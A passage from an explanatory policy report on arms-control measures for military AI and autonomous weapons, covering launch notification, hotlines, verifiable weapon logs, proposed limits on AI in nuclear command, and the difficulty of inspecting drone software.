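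The main drawback of separating nuclear from conventional systems is the expense of duplicating them, which is considerable for satellites. A state may also prefer to keep them mixed, because an enemy who cannot tell which launchers are nuclear may hesitate to attack any of them. Separation makes nuclear launchers easier to recognise and so easier to target. It is therefore most attractive to a state whose nuclear weapons would survive even if the enemy could identify them.

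### Notification, hotlines and limits on AI

Governments can more easily agree to notify each other of launches. Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow give each other at least 24 hours' notice of launches of intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles. Governments could extend this to peacetime tests of dual-capable missiles, and could announce the areas where autonomous patrols operate. They will not give a day's notice of an attack during a war. They can't give notice of an autonomous weapon's shots at all, because they don't know when it will fire.

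A hotline can help after a clash because leaders may take hours to decide how to respond, though it is far too slow to stop two drone swarms that finish fighting in four minutes. It also gives leaders no reason to believe a caller who blames a malfunction.

Records could make such an explanation more believable. A military could log what each weapon sensed and did, and regularly send the opponent a digital fingerprint of the log, a short code calculated from the file. After an incident, it could release the file, and the opponent could check that it matched the code. A match would prove that nobody had changed the log after the military sent the code, but the log could still have been false when the machine wrote it. Releasing the file would also reveal something about how the weapon works, so a military might refuse to do so when the file is most needed.

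The Senate draft provides for a modest domestic repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in autonomous and AI systems. The Pentagon could use it to learn how often its weapons go wrong, provided that units report honestly.

For nuclear command, Saltini proposes that the five powers agree to a moratorium on high-risk AI models, with a scoring system to identify them. This would cover warning and decision support, which the Biden-Xi statement leaves out. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states first identify which features of AI systems they consider destabilising. Their approach is slower but probably more realistic, because governments that haven't agreed which functions need human control are unlikely to agree on scores for the software that performs them.

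### Verifying software

Any agreement on autonomy is hard to verify because inspectors cannot see autonomy. Under New START, inspectors could count missiles and the warheads on them, but a drone's autonomy lies in its software, which its owner can change in minutes.

Suppose a state has 10,000 drones and has secretly installed forbidden software on 100 of them. Inspectors who can read the software perfectly have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation if they examine about 300 drones at random, which is a manageable number. But an inspection only shows what software is installed that day, so if the state waits until the inspectors leave to install the forbidden software, they will find nothing however many drones they examine.

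States would also resist letting others inspect their code. An opponent who could read it might learn how to deceive a drone or disable a nuclear command system, so a check meant to build confidence could make a state feel less secure.

States sometimes keep promises that nobody can verify. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and most of its members appear to have kept to it, though the Soviet Union violated it by secretly running a huge weapons programme. Whether a state keeps such a promise depends on how much it would gain by cheating. A government that keeps a human in charge of its own nuclear weapons mainly protects itself from a mistaken launch, so it has little reason to break that promise unless it doubts that its forces could retaliate after an attack. It has more reason to cheat with conventional drones, because if jamming cuts an army off from its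 drones, the army may lose a battle by obeying a rule that requires human control.

Physical limits are easier to check than software. A drone with fuel for 100 kilometres cannot reach a radar 1,000 kilometres inland unless someone first carries it within range, as Ukraine did by truck with the drones that struck Russian bombers. A launch console requires two people if its two keys are too far apart for one person to turn together. To confirm this, inspectors would need access to launch centres, which governments would be very reluctant to give. A dishonest government could also wire around the keys, but an inspector is more likely to find an extra cable than a changed line among several million lines of code.
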